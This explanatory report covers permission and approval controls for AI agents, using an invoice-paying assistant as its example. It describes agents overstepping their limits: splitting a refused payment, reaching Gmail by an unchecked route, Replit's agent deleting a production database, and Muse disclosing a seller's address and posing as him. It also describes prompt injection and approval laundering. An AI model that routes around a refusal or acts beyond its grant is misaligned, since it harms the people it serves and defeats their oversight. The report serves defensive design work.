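| Kind of action | Example | Most suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's job never requires it | Changing the supplier register | Fixed boundary |
| Frequent and easy to describe | Paying a registered supplier less than 5,000 euros | Standing "allow" rule with limits |
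| Easy to undo, with little harm in the meantime | Reorganising copies of old invoices | Acting first, with later inspection |
| Varied and hard to describe in rules | Running commands to fix a program | Automated review inside a sandbox |
| A long task with several reasonable routes | Moving the firm's records to new software | Plan approval, with guards on risky steps |
| Rare, costly and hard to undo | Paying a new account | Approval by someone who can check the facts |

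Software practitioners' answers to Salerno and colleagues support a similar conclusion. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan. This matters most for plan approval, because a person who approved one plan has not agreed to another.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterward works better for file changes than for access to secrets, because nobody can undo that access. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel before the action runs automatically. A countdown would be dangerous for a payment to a new account, because the money would be sent if the clerk were away.

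Automated review works best when the user's request and a few known facts are enough to judge an action. The model should refer other decisions, such as whether to approve a payment to a new account, to the finance clerk.

An "ask" rule is useful only if the person will know more when the prompt appears than when setting the rule. The finance clerk will, because by then the clerk can phone the supplier and check the account number. Someone who already knows that the assistant should never read private messages gains nothing by postponing the decision, and Yan's participants often changed their answer when the prompt came.

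## How the controls are bypassed

A bypass occurs when an action takes effect despite a control meant to prevent it. If the firm never set up such a control, or gave the assistant more access than its work required, the fault is an excessive grant. After a bypass, the firm has to find out why its check did not stop the action, whereas an excessive grant requires it to narrow the permission or add a check.

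The firm's payment policy could fail in three ways. The assistant could pay through the bank's website, where the policy doesn't apply. The supplier register could contain a false account number, so that the policy check compares the payment with the wrong number. Or the assistant could make several payments that the policy allows individually but that add up to more than the firm wanted to allow.

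### A path that no check covers

An agent with several tools often has more than one way to reach the same resource, and a check on one tool does not cover the others. In tests by Michael and Roesner, ChatGPT's agent mode reached Gmail through a remote browser without the approval that chat mode required, because the approval rule covered only ChatGPT's own connection to Gmail. Michael and Roesner also cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, which found a mismatch between the permissions users choose for single interactions and the broader ones that take effect.

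One remedy is to move the check closer to the resource. Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point. A check next to the model can use the request and the conversation, but it misses calls that take another route. A check in the service that holds the resource covers more routes, but it often receives only the caller's credential. The researchers therefore recommend several layers of checks. For the invoice, the host could compare the payment with Alice's request, and the bank could refuse any payee the firm has not registered with it, whether the order comes from the payment server or the website.

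If Meta's explanation is correct, the Instagram takeovers are another example of bypassed controls, because one way to change an account had no working check on who was making the request.

Agents may look for another route after a refusal. Salerno and colleagues describe this as part of how agents are designed. It is often useful, for example when an agent can finish a task without sensitive data. Whether the new route is a bypass depends on what the person meant to refuse. They distinguish forbidding an agent to read a password file, which doesn't rule out getting the password from somewhere else, from forbidding every action that requires the password.

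Agents can also pass information to each other if one can write somewhere that another can read, so isolation has to cover every such place.

### A check with false or incomplete information

A check can run on every action and still give the wrong answer because its information is wrong or incomplete. Prompt injection can mislead a model that reviews actions, and a corrupted memory entry can mislead any check that relies on it. A human reviewer can't object to an account number that the approval prompt leaves out.

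The action that runs can also differ from the one a person approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work by Yang Wang on such cases, which Wang calls "approval laundering". The host can prevent this by storing the approved call and running it unchanged.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose the print shop sends a larger bill of 8,400 euros. The firm's policy denies any payment above 5,000 euros, so the host refuses to pay it. The assistant then proposes two payments of 4,200 euros. The policy allows them because both are below the limit and go to the registered account during office hours. The print shop receives the full 8,400 euros, although the firm set the limit to stop bills of that size. An agent might split the payment even without an attacker, if it is looking for another way to complete its task.

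A check for repeated invoice numbers would stop the second payment, but it would also stop legitimate payments in instalments. It would not help if the supplier had split the work between two invoices.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* distinguishes local violations, which can be seen in the proposed call itself, from cumulative ones, which can be seen only by considering earlier steps. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains invoice rows that the user's instruction excluded.

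### Approval based on consequences

The paper proposes an approval system called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitor outside the agent records each tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and never relies on the agent's description of them. A file that the agent writes inherits the recorded sources of all its inputs, much as labels combine in information flow control. The monitor classifies each consequential action before it runs as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence is not treated as evidence of safety.

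The approval prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and describes the combined effect in one statement, with links to the events that support it. In the auditor example, the prompt shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The person then judges whether that breaks the restriction. For the second payment to the print shop, a similar prompt could show that the total would reach 8,400 euros.

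The researchers tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
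| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new prompt than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each prompt led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30. One statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

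Participants also knew less about the tasks than someone supervising their own agent would, and they saw far more unsafe requests than most users do. When unsafe requests are rare, people may stop reading even a good approval prompt.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each completed 120 runs with an attack and 120 without.

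| Model | Attack runs with an unsafe effect: blocking off → on | Legitimate runs completed: blocking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 → 6 | 104 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 → 7 | 110 → 106 |

This is a large reduction with a small drawback, but the attacks came from only 24 templates, repeated with variations. The monitor also depends on complete records. In a diagnostic test, it detected 86.2% of cumulative violations with full records and 63.8% when some were missing. An agent that acts through an unmonitored browser could therefore bypass this control too. When records were missing, blocking every "unknown" action reduced the share of legitimate runs completed to 76.7%. The researchers suggest instead referring unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

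### Combined permissions

A firm can also look for dangerous combinations of permissions before it deploys its agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing each permission separately misses what several agents can do together. Parisel's method maps which agents can influence one another. It draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold:

1. U can write to something that V reads, or the two can communicate directly.
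2. The resources they can use are far enough apart in the organisation.

The distance between two actions is

d = F · 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, where the whole organisation has depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering belong to the same division at depth 1. With F = 1.75, a finance resource and an engineering resource are about 0.22 apart, while resources in two different finance teams are about 0.05 apart. The firm chooses the distance at which influence is serious enough to count.

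The method then treats each agent as if it held the permissions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. It flags three patterns:

- One agent can approve another's access and also influence that agent.
- An agent can influence the agent that approves its access.
- A chain of influence links areas that the firm's policy requires to stay separate.

One agent might request changes to the supplier register and also write the report that a second agent reads before approving them. Both agents need their permissions to do their jobs, but the first can influence the second's decision through the report. A firm could remove the first agent's right to write the report or have a person approve the changes.

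A flagged pattern warrants review but does not show that anything harmful has happened. Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company of ten agents, so it is unclear how many false alarms the method would raise in a real company.

A distance threshold set for links between departments can also miss risks within one department. If the mailbox, the shared memory and the supplier register all belong to finance, it would miss the mail agent's influence on the payment assistant. A lower threshold would catch that influence but also flag more harmless links. Parisel leaves such local interactions to ordinary least-privilege controls.

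The method would not catch the split payment either. Both payments use the same permission on the same resource, so the distance between them is zero. The firm needs a control that tracks how often an agent uses a permission or how much it pays in total.

### Limits on totals

A limit on totals makes each decision depend on earlier ones. If x₁ to xₖ are the payments already made in some group, the payment server allows a new payment x only if

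x₁ + … + xₖ + x ≤ B,

where B is the limit for the group. With B set at 5,000 euros for the print shop's bill, the first payment of 4,200 euros goes through and the second does not.

Agents that share a spending limit can exceed it if each agent keeps its own total, because each could spend the full amount. The payment server should keep the total instead, since every agent's payments pass through it. The server also has to add each payment to the total before releasing the payment. Otherwise, two payments that arrive together could both be approved even if their sum exceeds the limit.

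The firm must also decide which payments to add up:

| Group | What the limit controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One invoice | Splitting a bill into smaller payments | Related bills count separately |
| One supplier in a month | Repeated bills from the same supplier | A busy month may exceed the limit |
| All agents in a day | The firm's total loss in a day | Small wrong payments still go through |

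A daily payment limit caps losses even if nobody detects an attack or understands why the agent acted. If a firm's agents can pay out at most 20,000 euros a day and the firm discovers a fraud after three days, it can lose at most 60,000 euros. The limit does not distinguish good payments from bad ones, so it should supplement checks on account numbers. To avoid blocking legitimate payments on a busy day, the firm could refer payments above the limit to finance staff.

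Limits on information are much harder to define. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that is allowed to read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts. By combining them, it could infer a relationship that none of them discloses alone. Database researchers have long known that a series of individually harmless queries can reveal a protected fact. Their remedies include auditing queries and adding random noise to the answers, but according to Surapani and colleagues, these do not carry over to agents that combine text from many tools.

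Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for agent authorisation. The mechanisms did worst at limiting combined information. Only information flow control and provenance tokens, which record an action's history, met this requirement even partly, and no mechanism limited the total use of information according to the original task. The Cumulative Consent Ledger comes closer because it compares the combined effect of several steps with the user's restriction. However, it tracks only which sources went into a file, not what a reader could infer from the file.

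### Excessive grants

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. It did not need to bypass a control because its configuration already gave it write access. The relevant control is a fixed boundary, such as a sandbox and credentials that reach only a development copy of the database. Requiring a person to approve each deletion might also have helped, but only if that person had noticed which database the agent was about to delete.

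The case of Meta's Muse agent is less clear. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse agreed to a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, adds that Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers.

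Muse could disclose the home address because it could both read it and message strangers. Meta has said that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. If that check was supposed to cover home addresses, the disclosure bypassed it. Otherwise, the case looks like one of excessive permissions. The published accounts do not explain why no confirmation request appeared.

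In either case, the relevant control would have been runtime approval of the message containing the address. A rule against ever sharing the address would have prevented a pickup sale at Robb's home, but an approval prompt would have let him decide once he knew who the buyer was and whether he would be home.

Approving that one message would not have stopped Muse from later claiming that Robb was there. The buyer told the Guardian that he thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. If Muse had been required to write under its own name, as an agent acting for Robb, the buyer would at least have known that no person had confirmed the meeting.
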